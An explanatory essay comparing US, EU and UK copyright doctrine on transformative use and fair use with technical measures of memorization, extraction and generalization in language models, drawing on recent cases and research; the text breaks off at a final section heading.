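# Using legal tests of transformative use to tell memorization from generalization in AI models

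## How memorization, generalization and copying are defined

Generative AI models are programs trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound or code. Most of their output is new, at least as a sequence of words or pixels, but some of it closely repeats the training material. Machine-learning researchers want to tell the two apart, partly because repetition can leak private data and partly because a model that can only repeat has learned very little. Judges in copyright cases make a related distinction. US law sometimes allows people to use protected works without permission, and it counts in their favour if the use is *transformative*, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character and doesn't simply replace the original. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits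 over generative AI.

Their article compares two outputs from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) Meta has released for download. Given a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated nearly the whole 304-page book. The output was a 99.2% match in a simple text comparison, and most of the differences were formatting, or American spelling where the reference copy had British. Lemley and Cooper then tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Given the first few sentences, the model continued in roughly Kadrey's manner, with a hard-boiled narrator and demons in Los Angeles, but nothing it wrote came close to reproducing the book's text, even with prompts of other lengths.

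Counting matching words would separate these two outputs, but it would miss that the second also draws on Kadrey's book, though not on its wording. The second output calls its narrator James Stark, known as Sandman Slim, and neither name was in the prompt. He has spent eleven years in Hell, which is also Kadrey's premise. The match in the first output doesn't by itself show where the words came from. A model can produce a known sentence because it stored the sentence, because the words were easy to guess, or because the user had just typed them. A sound measurement has to rule out the last two explanations, and it needs another way to detect a borrowed name or plot.

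### Tokens and the probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate decoding procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Most commercial services instead default to drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the output varies from run to run.

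Take the prompt "once upon a". Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, suppose for illustration that a model gives "time" a probability of 0.95 here, with a little left over for words like "midnight", thanks to Poe. Suppose further that "there" then gets 0.60, and "lived" after that gets 0.50. The probability of the three-token continuation is the product:

P(time, there, lived) = 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.285

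The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and every token before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of tokens that each have a 90% probability. Fifty of them have a combined probability of about 0.5%, and a hundred about 0.0027%. Several words would fit at many points in ordinary prose, so even a very good model normally gives a long passage a tiny probability.

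That is why the *Harry Potter* result is so strange. After "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the model assigned a very high probability to the next token in the book, and it continued to favour the book's wording for about three hundred pages. Researchers who have the model's weights can discover this without sampling thousands of outputs, by feeding in the passage and reading off the probability of each token. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model will output the whole passage. If it is 0.1% for a given prompt, a user who sends that prompt a thousand times should expect to see the passage about once.

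### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Memorization is a model's encoding of a specific training item. The evidence for it is that the model gives the item a probability too high to be explained by general predictability. Output that matches the training data is not enough by itself. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives a simple example. If a user types "Repeat after me" and then the first line of *Harry Potter*, a chatbot will print that line. It would also repeat a sentence written this morning, which it could not have been trained on, so the match is not evidence of memorization.

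*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a less obvious example. The question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer might well appear in the training data, but a model that can do arithmetic can get it right without having stored the answer.

How high is too high, then? Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the item with matched controls, which are items like it in source, form and length that the model cannot have seen in training. Morris and colleagues compare models instead. They ask how many bits the trained model saves in describing a passage, beyond what a reference model of text in general already saves. In terms of probabilities, that is

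memorized bits = log₂ (trained model's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

or zero where the reference model does at least as well. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2^-100 and the trained model gives it 2^-20, the trained model has memorized 80 bits of it. For the sum, two models that can both do arithmetic give similar probabilities, and the difference is close to nothing.

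So one group compares how a single model handles different texts, and the other compares different models on the same text. Both baselines have problems. Good matched controls can be hard to find. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger reference model, trained on everything the smaller model saw and much more. Their method would therefore count a famous passage that both models had memorized as generalization.

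Extraction and regurgitation concern a model's output, while memorization concerns the model itself. Extraction is getting a model to output memorized training data exactly or almost exactly. Regurgitation is output that repeats training data exactly or almost exactly, whether or not anyone tried to obtain it. This is Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for accidental repetition, but the broader definition is more convenient for measurement because the output doesn't show what the user intended.

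A successful extraction shows that the model had memorized the passage, but a failed one shows much less, since another prompt might have worked and a commercial product may filter out the text before users see it. The failure to extract *Sandman Slim* therefore doesn't prove that Llama memorized none of the book.

### Why memorization and generalization are not opposites

Generalization is a model's ability to produce or predict material it was not trained on, using patterns learned across many examples. Cooper and Grimmelmann's example is a set of AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No such scene exists in *Star Wars*, so the image generator had no original to copy. It combined what it had learned about Vader and about bicycle accidents.

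English grammar suggests that one learner can both generalize and memorize. A competent speaker applies a rule to get from "jump" to "jumped" and has to remember that "go" becomes "went". Learning theory, however, long treated the two abilities as rivals, on the view that "generalization begins where memorization ends". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) turns the observation about grammar into a mathematical model. Each training example is a list of random numbers labeled plus or minus one. A hidden rule sets the label for most examples, and a coin toss sets it for the rest, so the network can get those right only by storing them. The network has to apply the rule to new examples and also recall the random labels.

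Farné and colleagues found that a network with enough spare capacity can both memorize and generalize. In the simpler kinds of network, however, the settings that work best for learning the rule can hurt recall. Deeper networks reduced this conflict considerably in an experiment with images.

An experiment on an actual language model also suggests that memorization does not have to crowd out generalization. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize. As the pressure on GPT-2 Small went from none to full, accuracy on questions seen in training rose, while accuracy on unseen questions fell by only 0.003 on one benchmark and 0.002 on another. This evidence is limited because GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards and answering quiz questions is very different from writing fiction.

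A single output can contain both memorization and generalization. A chatbot writing about Orwell may recall a sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* exactly and then make an original point about it. Ordinary output also shares many short runs of words with the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, had models continue everyday sentences and searched the full training corpus for matches. The longest shared run averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when the prompt was the start of a training document. At the extreme, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports answers to innocent prompts in which nearly all the text matched existing web pages, often in snippets from several of them.

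Most short matches are weak evidence of memorization, because English is full of stock phrases. According to Cooper, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction, but any such threshold is a convention. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe memorization as one extreme on a continuum of ways to learn, and where it starts depends on how close and how long a copy must be. A single label rarely fits a whole output, so it is more useful to ask how much of the output the model memorized, and which parts.

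### What copyright law counts as copying

Copyright protects expression, not ideas. Anyone may write about a boy who discovers he is a wizard, but copyright protects Rowling's sentences and, to some extent, her developed characters. To win an infringement case, the owner of a valid copyright must show that the defendant copied the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Direct proof of copying is rare, so owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. For an AI model, access depends largely on whether the work was in the training data.

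Substantial similarity is the legal finding that a work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe, and it depends heavily on how ordinary people respond to the two works. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two decisions. One court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Another held that "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable. Because the second phrase is longer, no threshold on the number of matching words could produce both results.

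Memorization in the technical sense and copyright infringement can each occur without the other. A model that recites the fifty US states in alphabetical order is regurgitating, but it doesn't infringe copyright. The pictures of Vader in Telford are not memorization in the technical sense, but they may infringe because the character is recognizable. Lawyers call this non-literal copying, which means taking plot, character or other protected expression without repeating the words or pixels. The borrowings from *Sandman Slim* raise a milder form of the same issue, though a couple of names and a premise would probably not be enough to infringe.

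Scholars and courts also disagree about whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it was trained on. The US Copyright Act defines copies as objects from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition, even if nobody prompts it for the text. Lemley and Cooper recount that a Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. US courts had not decided the question by July 2026.

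Fair use comes in only after all this. It is a defence, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, who follow the order of a typical lawsuit, take it up after authorship and infringement. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. what kind of work the original is, for example fiction or factual writing;
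3. how much of the whole work the defendant took, and how important that part is;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts consider transformation under the first fair use factor. It may not measure generalization at all, because since the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision courts have judged it use by use. The same output might be transformative in a parody but not on a T-shirt, although what the model memorized is the same in both cases. Transformation is still attractive as a measure because it depends on whether a new work does more than substitute for an old one, which a word count doesn't capture.

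## What the legal tests of transformative use ask, and what can be measured

The term "transformative" comes from a 1990 law review article by Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York, and does not appear in the Copyright Act. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1994. Courts have applied it to a rap song, a search engine for books, smartphone software and a silkscreen portrait, and its meaning has varied somewhat between cases.

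### How the test developed

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned a rap song by 2 Live Crew that copied the opening line and bass riff of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and added lyrics that made fun of the original. Under the first fair use factor, the Supreme Court looked at whether a new work merely replaces the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character", altering it with "new expression, meaning, or message". The more a work does this, the less its commercial nature counts against it. The Court also considered the reason for borrowing. A parody has to borrow from the song it mocks so that listeners recognize the target, while a satire that uses a famous song to mock something else has less justification for borrowing.

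*Campbell* also limited what counts as market harm. Copyright protects against a new work that takes the original's customers by serving as a substitute, but not against a cruel parody that destroys demand for the original, as a bad review might. A fall in sales is therefore not enough by itself to show the relevant kind of harm.

A use can be transformative even if it adds no new expression. *Campbell* alone might suggest measuring transformation by the amount of new expression, but that measure fails for *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books in full and changed nothing in them. Its users could search for a word, see which books contained it and read snippets of about an eighth of a page. The federal appeals court in New York found this highly transformative, in an opinion by Leval himself, because people used the search engine to find out about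 books rather than to read them.

The court still considered how much text the public could see. Google withheld some snippets on every page and some pages in every book. Even with great effort, searchers could assemble no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. Leval wrote that the third factor depends mainly on how much of the work the public can get as a competing substitute, not on how much the defendant copied internally. The 16% figure resembles the result of an extraction study, except that the text was extracted from a search engine.

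*Google v. Oracle* (2021) also involved exact copying. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform for use in its Android phones. These lines specify the name of each ready-made function and how to use it, so copying them let programmers who knew Java start writing phone software right away. The Supreme Court held that this was fair use. The lines made up only 0.4% of the relevant Java code, and Google had written its own code to carry out the functions.

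The most recent of the four decisions made the test harder to pass. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of pictures from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. Warhol had cropped the photograph, flattened it, traced over it and coloured it orange. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) the Supreme Court nevertheless held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Her photograph and his print were both portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him.

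*Warhol* changed the test in three ways that matter here. The Court ruled on a particular use, the 2016 licence, rather than on the picture itself. It treated difference of purpose as a matter of degree, which courts must weigh against the commercial nature of the use. It also required defendants to give some other justification for copying when the new use is commercial and has much the same purpose as the original. The Court worried that if any new meaning were enough, authors would lose their right to control adaptations such as films of novels, which always add new expression.

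### Bartz, Kadrey and Ross

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco ruled on AI training two days apart. The first ruling, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned many of them and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, but he held that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

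Alsup compared the models to a reader who learns from books in order to write something different. That is close to saying that training is transformative because models generalize. He was willing to assume that Claude had also memorized the authors' books (whether a model's weights are a copy is a separate dispute). But Anthropic used software to catch infringing text before it reached users, and the authors did not allege that any got through. Alsup wrote that this would be a different case if infringing text had reached users.

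In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled for the AI company, but most of what he wrote favours authors. Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff of thirteen, wrote *Sandman Slim*, which Lemley and Cooper later failed to extract. Even with prompts designed to extract text, Meta's expert could not get a Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the plaintiffs' text "to matter". This finding covers only their books and the prompts that the experts tried. The evidence would have looked very different if J. K. Rowling had been a plaintiff and the model had been Llama 3.1 70B.

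The plaintiffs' second argument was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training data. Chhabria held that the law did not entitle them to that market. But he set out a third theory, market dilution, which he thought could have won. A model trained on copyrighted books can produce vast numbers of similar books at almost no cost, and these might crowd out the originals without copying a sentence from them. He doubted that AI would hurt sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but he expected lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson to suffer, along with typical romance and spy novels. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely argued this theory and had no evidence for it.

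Alsup had considered the same kind of competition and dismissed it. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to an explosion of competing works, which copyright law does not prohibit. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He is surely right about the difference in scale. Whether scale turns lawful competition into a harm under copyright law is less clear, since copyright does not give anyone ownership of a genre such as romance. Chhabria also admitted that his discussion of dilution rested on a general understanding of the technology, and the discussion did not decide the case.

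Dilution matters a great deal when memorization is used as a stand-in for unfair use, because a model that memorized nothing and generalized perfectly would do well on every test of copying but might dilute the market more than a model that could only repeat its training data. If higher courts accept Chhabria's theory, new output will no longer be enough to show that the use is harmless.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Ross had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from public court opinions and generated no text of its own. To train it, Ross hired a firm to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers took many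 of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors add to opinions on its Westlaw service. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair.

Ross argued that its purpose was different because its users never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court conceded that training was arguably a slightly different use, but looked at what the training was for. Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, and the court held that convenience does not justify copying. Ross had also advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

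The ruling binds courts in only three states and the Virgin Islands, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect its reasoning to come up almost at once in other AI lawsuits. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen objects to how the court handled merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger matters for short legal summaries because they can't differ much from the opinions they summarize.

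### The OpenAI litigation in New York

Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* produced an appeals ruling on generative AI. The next important decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a group of lawsuits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies asked him to rule for them on fair use without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that the motions were undecided. Three days later, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled.

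The two sides disagree first about how to describe the purpose of the copying. OpenAI's supporters describe what happens during training. In an excerpt that Rijo quotes, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that developers copy works to analyze them, not for anyone to read. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) presents the case as the most important opportunity yet to settle the matter. The publishers describe what the product does. According to the summary of their brief in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they say the companies copied articles to deliver news to readers, just as newspapers do. Ross lost to essentially this argument. OpenAI has a better reply than Ross had, because people use ChatGPT for many things besides reading the news, whereas Ross's system did one job.

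The publishers' argument about justification, which has more to do with machine learning, is that the companies' own experts admitted the models did not need news articles in order to generalize. If so, the copying may have been merely convenient, which is not enough under *Warhol*. But almost any single source is dispensable to a model trained on trillions of words. Every publisher could truthfully say that the model didn't need its articles, even if a model trained without any publisher's articles might be much worse. The justification therefore depends on whether the court considers one newspaper, all news, or all copyrighted text.

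On market harm, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief for the plaintiffs that a real market for training licences now exists. It cites deals such as OpenAI's with the publisher Axel Springer and Amazon's with *The New York Times*. Chhabria had refused to count lost fees from such licences. The usual objection to counting them is that the reasoning is circular, since a copyright owner can always show a loss by pointing to the fee it would have charged for the use in dispute. Several briefs supporting OpenAI also argue against the market dilution theory. The US government supports the defendants too. It told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

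The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sided with neither party. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not. The distinction is also useful for measurement, because a model can repeat a page it has just fetched without having memorized it, just as it can repeat a user's prompt.

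### Which parts of the test can be measured

The decisions raise at least five separate questions. For some of them, measurements come fairly close to what judges look for, but for one of them no measurement exists.

| Legal question | Measurable proxy | What the proxy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How much was taken? (factor three) | Number of matching words or pixels; share of the source that users can get out of the system | Whether the matching part is the most valuable part; what counts as the whole work |
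| How far does the expression differ? (factor one, and substantial similarity) | Text or image similarity, compared with the similarity to be expected without copying; ratings by human readers | Which of the shared elements copyright protects |
| Does the purpose differ? (factor one) | None | Judges look at the product, its marketing and how people use it |
| Does the new work substitute for the old? (factor four) | For direct substitution, the text available to users and evidence that customers switched; for dilution, sales of similar works with and without AI competition | Whether the law counts this kind of harm; what caused the change in sales |
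| Was the copying justified? (factor one) | Partial: the loss in performance when developers train without the work or with a free replacement | Whether the new work comments on the old one; how much need is enough |

Measuring the amount taken requires a denominator, the whole work that the copied part is compared with. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine printed about 300 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, or 0.15% of the roughly 200,000-word manuscript. The Supreme Court still found that the magazine had taken the heart of the book, Ford's account of why he pardoned Nixon. Ross pointed out that it had used less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit replied that each headnote is a complete work, which makes the share 100%.

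The two courts in the Ross case measured the third factor differently. Judge Stephanos Bibas of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware ruled against Ross in February 2025, but found that the third factor favored Ross because no headnotes reached the public, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The appeals court compared what Ross took with what it needed, and found that the factor weighed against Ross. An auditor can't resolve that disagreement, but can avoid hiding it by separately reporting the number of matching words, the share of the source they make up, and the share of the output they make up.

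To assess the difference in expression, Bibas compared the headnotes with both the memo questions and the court opinions. A headnote and a memo question about the same opinion will naturally resemble each other, because both draw on the opinion's wording. Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched a memo question but differed a good deal from the opinion. Bibas found that for 2,243 of them, about four in five, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The opinion served the same purpose as a matched control in a test for memorization, by showing how much similarity to expect if nobody had copied the headnote.

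This comparison works for borrowed wording but much less well for a borrowed plot. Peter Henderson, Xuechen Li and colleagues made an early attempt to connect the law with technical methods in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023). They reviewed US fair use decisions, tested whether models would reproduce books and code, and considered what developers could do about it, such as filtering training data and outputs. One of their main points was that blocking exact matches is not enough, because a model can swap some letters for digits and still reproduce the book, or change every sentence and keep the story. They wanted similarity measures closer to what courts consider, but did not claim that any such measure would guarantee fair use.

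Substitution is measured differently because much of the evidence lies outside the model. In *Harper & Row*, *Time* magazine had agreed to publish an excerpt from Ford's book but refused to pay the remaining $12,500 after *The Nation* published first, which was clear proof of a lost sale. In the Ross case, the evidence was that law firms switched to Ross. For a chatbot, the closest technical measurement is how much of a work an ordinary user could obtain from it. The large samples of user conversations in the OpenAI case might help measure that.

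Dilution is much harder to measure. Suppose that sales of human-written spy novels fall by a fifth after AI-generated ones appear. The AI novels might have caused the drop, or readers might have moved to television. Even if the AI novels caused it, the plaintiffs would want to show that training on their books mattered, since a model trained only on licensed and public-domain fiction might have reduced sales just as much. A good test would compare sales under the two models with everything else the same, but nobody can run that experiment. Economists could estimate parts of the effect, but a novelty score for the model's output would be of almost no use in measuring its size.

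Judges also disagree about how much the fourth factor should weigh. Chhabria called it the most important one, relying on *Harper & Row*. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticizes Bibas for treating it that way. Under *Campbell*, courts must weigh the four factors together, and the Supreme Court has never given a formula for doing so. Combining the five measurements into one transformation score would therefore mean inventing the weights.

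### The objection from purpose

A more basic objection is that, since *Warhol*, transformation has depended mainly on the purpose of a use, which nobody can determine from the text alone. Courts found Google's scans transformative although they were perfect copies, but not the use of *Orange Prince* on the magazine cover, although it looked quite unlike Goldsmith's photograph. Any similarity score would rank these two uses in the opposite order.

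A 2026 decision strengthens the objection. The company UpCodes had republished technical standards word for word after governments wrote them into building codes. In April, the Third Circuit found that this was probably fair use because UpCodes was telling people what the law is, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Five months later, the same court ruled against Ross, whose users never saw the copied text.

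As an argument against a similarity score that claims to measure transformation, this seems right, and no improvement in the score would help. The same paragraph from a novel could appear in a review, in a pirated edition or in the results of a plagiarism checker, and every measurement of the words would give the same answer. (California's separate transformative test for a celebrity's likeness does depend more on what the artist added.)

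But purpose is only one part of fair use. In *Authors Guild*, the court had already found a transformative purpose and still examined how much text users could obtain, because a search engine that displayed whole books would also have replaced them. It found that the search engine displayed at most 16% of a book, in fragments. In *Kadrey*, the court rejected one of the authors' theories of market harm because of the 50-word limit. Alsup left open how he would have ruled if Claude's users had received infringing text. In each case, a different amount of copied text in the output could have changed the result, even if the purpose of the copying had stayed the same.

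A work's content can also be evidence of its purpose. The majority in *Warhol* said that courts should consider a new work's meaning where this helps them decide whether its purpose is distinct, for example because it comments on the original. A court has to read a parody to know that it is a parody. A model's output can be evidence in a similar way. If a developer says that it copied books only so that a model could learn how language works, but the model prints one of those books nearly in full for anyone who types the first line, a judge could reasonably conclude that the product has a second use, as a way to read the book. The output wouldn't refute the developer's account of why it trained the model.

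## Choosing what to test: the model, one output or ordinary use

Even if a chatbot prints most of a novel for anyone who types its first line, it matters how many people type that line. An evaluator who probes the model's weights may find the novel there. One who reads a typical answer will probably find nothing copied, and one who searches millions of conversations may find a handful of copied sentences. All three can be right because they tested different things. Probing the weights helps to show whether the model is itself a copy of the book, and reading an output helps to show whether that output infringes. Searching conversations shows what the product does for the people who use it, which matters more for fair use.

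### Testing the weights

When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it showed that GPT-4 could continue a *Times* article about taxi drivers for hundreds of words, with only scattered differences from the original. OpenAI called this "misuse". The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the *Times* should also sue the toothpick industry, because if you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point, convert the length to binary and translate that into English, you can find any message, including today's lead article. On this view, the copying comes from the prompt, and the model is a neutral tool.

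Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that training makes a model much better at producing some texts than others, whereas a toothpick yields every text equally well to someone who already knows what to look for. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*, so the difference must lie in the weights. They therefore treat a model that has memorized a substantial part of a work as a copy of it, even if nobody asks for the text. They don't claim that every such copy infringes, since fair use might excuse it.

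In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object that a successful extraction doesn't prove that the model contains a copy. A PDF counts as a copy because ordinary software can reproduce the document exactly. An encrypted PDF holds the same information, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy. They think extraction is more like recovering a deleted file with special tools than like opening a PDF, because the researchers bring so much knowledge of their own. To extract passages from *The Great Gatsby*, for example, researchers prompted a model with other passages from the book.

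This objection is stronger when the key is larger, meaning that the prompts must supply more of the text. With *Harry Potter*, a few words that any fan could supply were enough to extract three hundred pages. If researchers have to type fifty words of a novel to get the next fifty, and do this thousands of times, they need to have the book already. The results would still be good evidence of memorization, since each prompt doesn't contain the words that follow it, but the comparison with an encrypted file would be much more plausible. Anyone making a claim about what the weights contain should therefore report the length of the prompts, the source of their wording and the number of attempts.

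Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will settle on a practical test: a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier article, but that one interprets the statutory definition, while this one predicts how judges will apply it. Nobody has yet defined "straightforward". If a passage appears once in a thousand attempts, a researcher with a script can get it easily, but someone typing by hand would find it almost impossible to get. US judges have so far considered only a cruder claim, that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data, and have generally rejected it.

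The Munich and London rulings of November 2025 dealt with the harder question of whether a model's weights can count as copies. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, on both the lyrics in the model and those in ChatGPT's answers. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency argued that Stability AI had dealt in infringing copies by importing the trained Stable Diffusion model into the UK. According to the law firm Herzog's summary, the High Court rejected this because it did not consider the weights to be copies.

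The Munich decision has drawn much criticism. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its purpose. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that you cannot open a file of weights and read a song in it. But you can't hear a song by reading the bytes of an MP3 file either, because you need a player. The dispute is about whether giving a language model a short prompt is similar enough to playing an MP3 file.

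The two rulings may conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in its answers. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty got its watermark to appear by imitating the exact grammar and structure of its own captions, and a watermark is not a photograph. Lemley and Cooper's test might produce both results. But the courts also applied different national laws to different kinds of model, and both are trial courts, so neither ruling settles the law even in its own country. The same weights can contain one song and not another, so no test can show whether a model is a copy in general, and an evaluator has to test each work separately.

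### Judging one output

Haviv and colleagues would rather start from outputs. They mainly argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. The pictures of Vader in Telford illustrate why it isn't necessary, and the recited list of states illustrates why it isn't sufficient. They add that models often memorize generic material with little or no copyright protection, such as the standard mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts, so tests of memorization tend to overstate the risk of infringement.

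Copyright law distinguishes between thin and thick protection. A news article that mainly conveys facts has thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel with developed characters has thick protection, which also covers non-literal copying. Searching for long runs of matching words is therefore a reasonable test for copied news reports, but it will miss much of the copying that can infringe in fiction.

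For any given output, they recommend asking:

1. Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does the similarity persist across diverse prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

An evaluator can begin assessing similarity by comparing the output with its source. Checking whether the similarity persists takes many more prompts, and assessing access requires estimating what a model would have produced without training on the work. Persistence is useful evidence about the cause of a match, because a similarity that appears across many different prompts probably didn't come from the wording of any one of them. But it shouldn't be required, because a copy that appears only once can still infringe.

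Cooper and Grimmelmann had already answered part of this argument. They agree that memorization and infringement are different, and they take no position on who should win the pending lawsuits. But they object to treating copying as something that happens only when a user sends a prompt. If a company refuses some requests, or checks each answer against a database of protected works, its chatbot will appear not to copy those works even though the weights haven't changed. If the company later releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without those safeguards.

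Haviv and colleagues also rely on cases in which US courts held that a machine's user made the copy. In one, about a cable company's remote recording service, the court reasoned that the subscriber chose the programme and pressed the button. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison with a video recorder. A recorder can copy anything equally well, whereas what a model memorizes depends partly on its developer's choice of training data and methods. Their reply is strongest when a short, innocent prompt produces a long copied passage. If the user has pasted in half an article to get the other half, the comparison with a recorder seems fairer.

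The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon decide how closely an answer has to follow its source to infringe. In *Like Company v. Google*, the operator of several Hungarian websites complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles. Gemini can fetch web pages while answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation), so it can repeat an article without having memorized it. For this reason, Guadamuz (2026) stressed the need to keep training and output apart in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, written after the hearing.

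Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, gave his view on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he called the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that EU law generally permits training under its exception for text and data mining. He also proposed a test for the chatbot's answers, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarizes in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). A chatbot is allowed to report the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's right of reproduction if it reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. It also matters whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall.

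Szpunar's test combines similarity with substitution, which US law treats separately. He also thinks that a chatbot generally infringes another right, the right to make an article available to the public, when the article's expression is *systematically* recognizable in its answers about the article. A single output can't show this, so an evaluator would have to ask many questions of the kind users ask and count how often the expression appears. The judges have begun deliberating and don't have to follow his advice.

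### Measuring ordinary use

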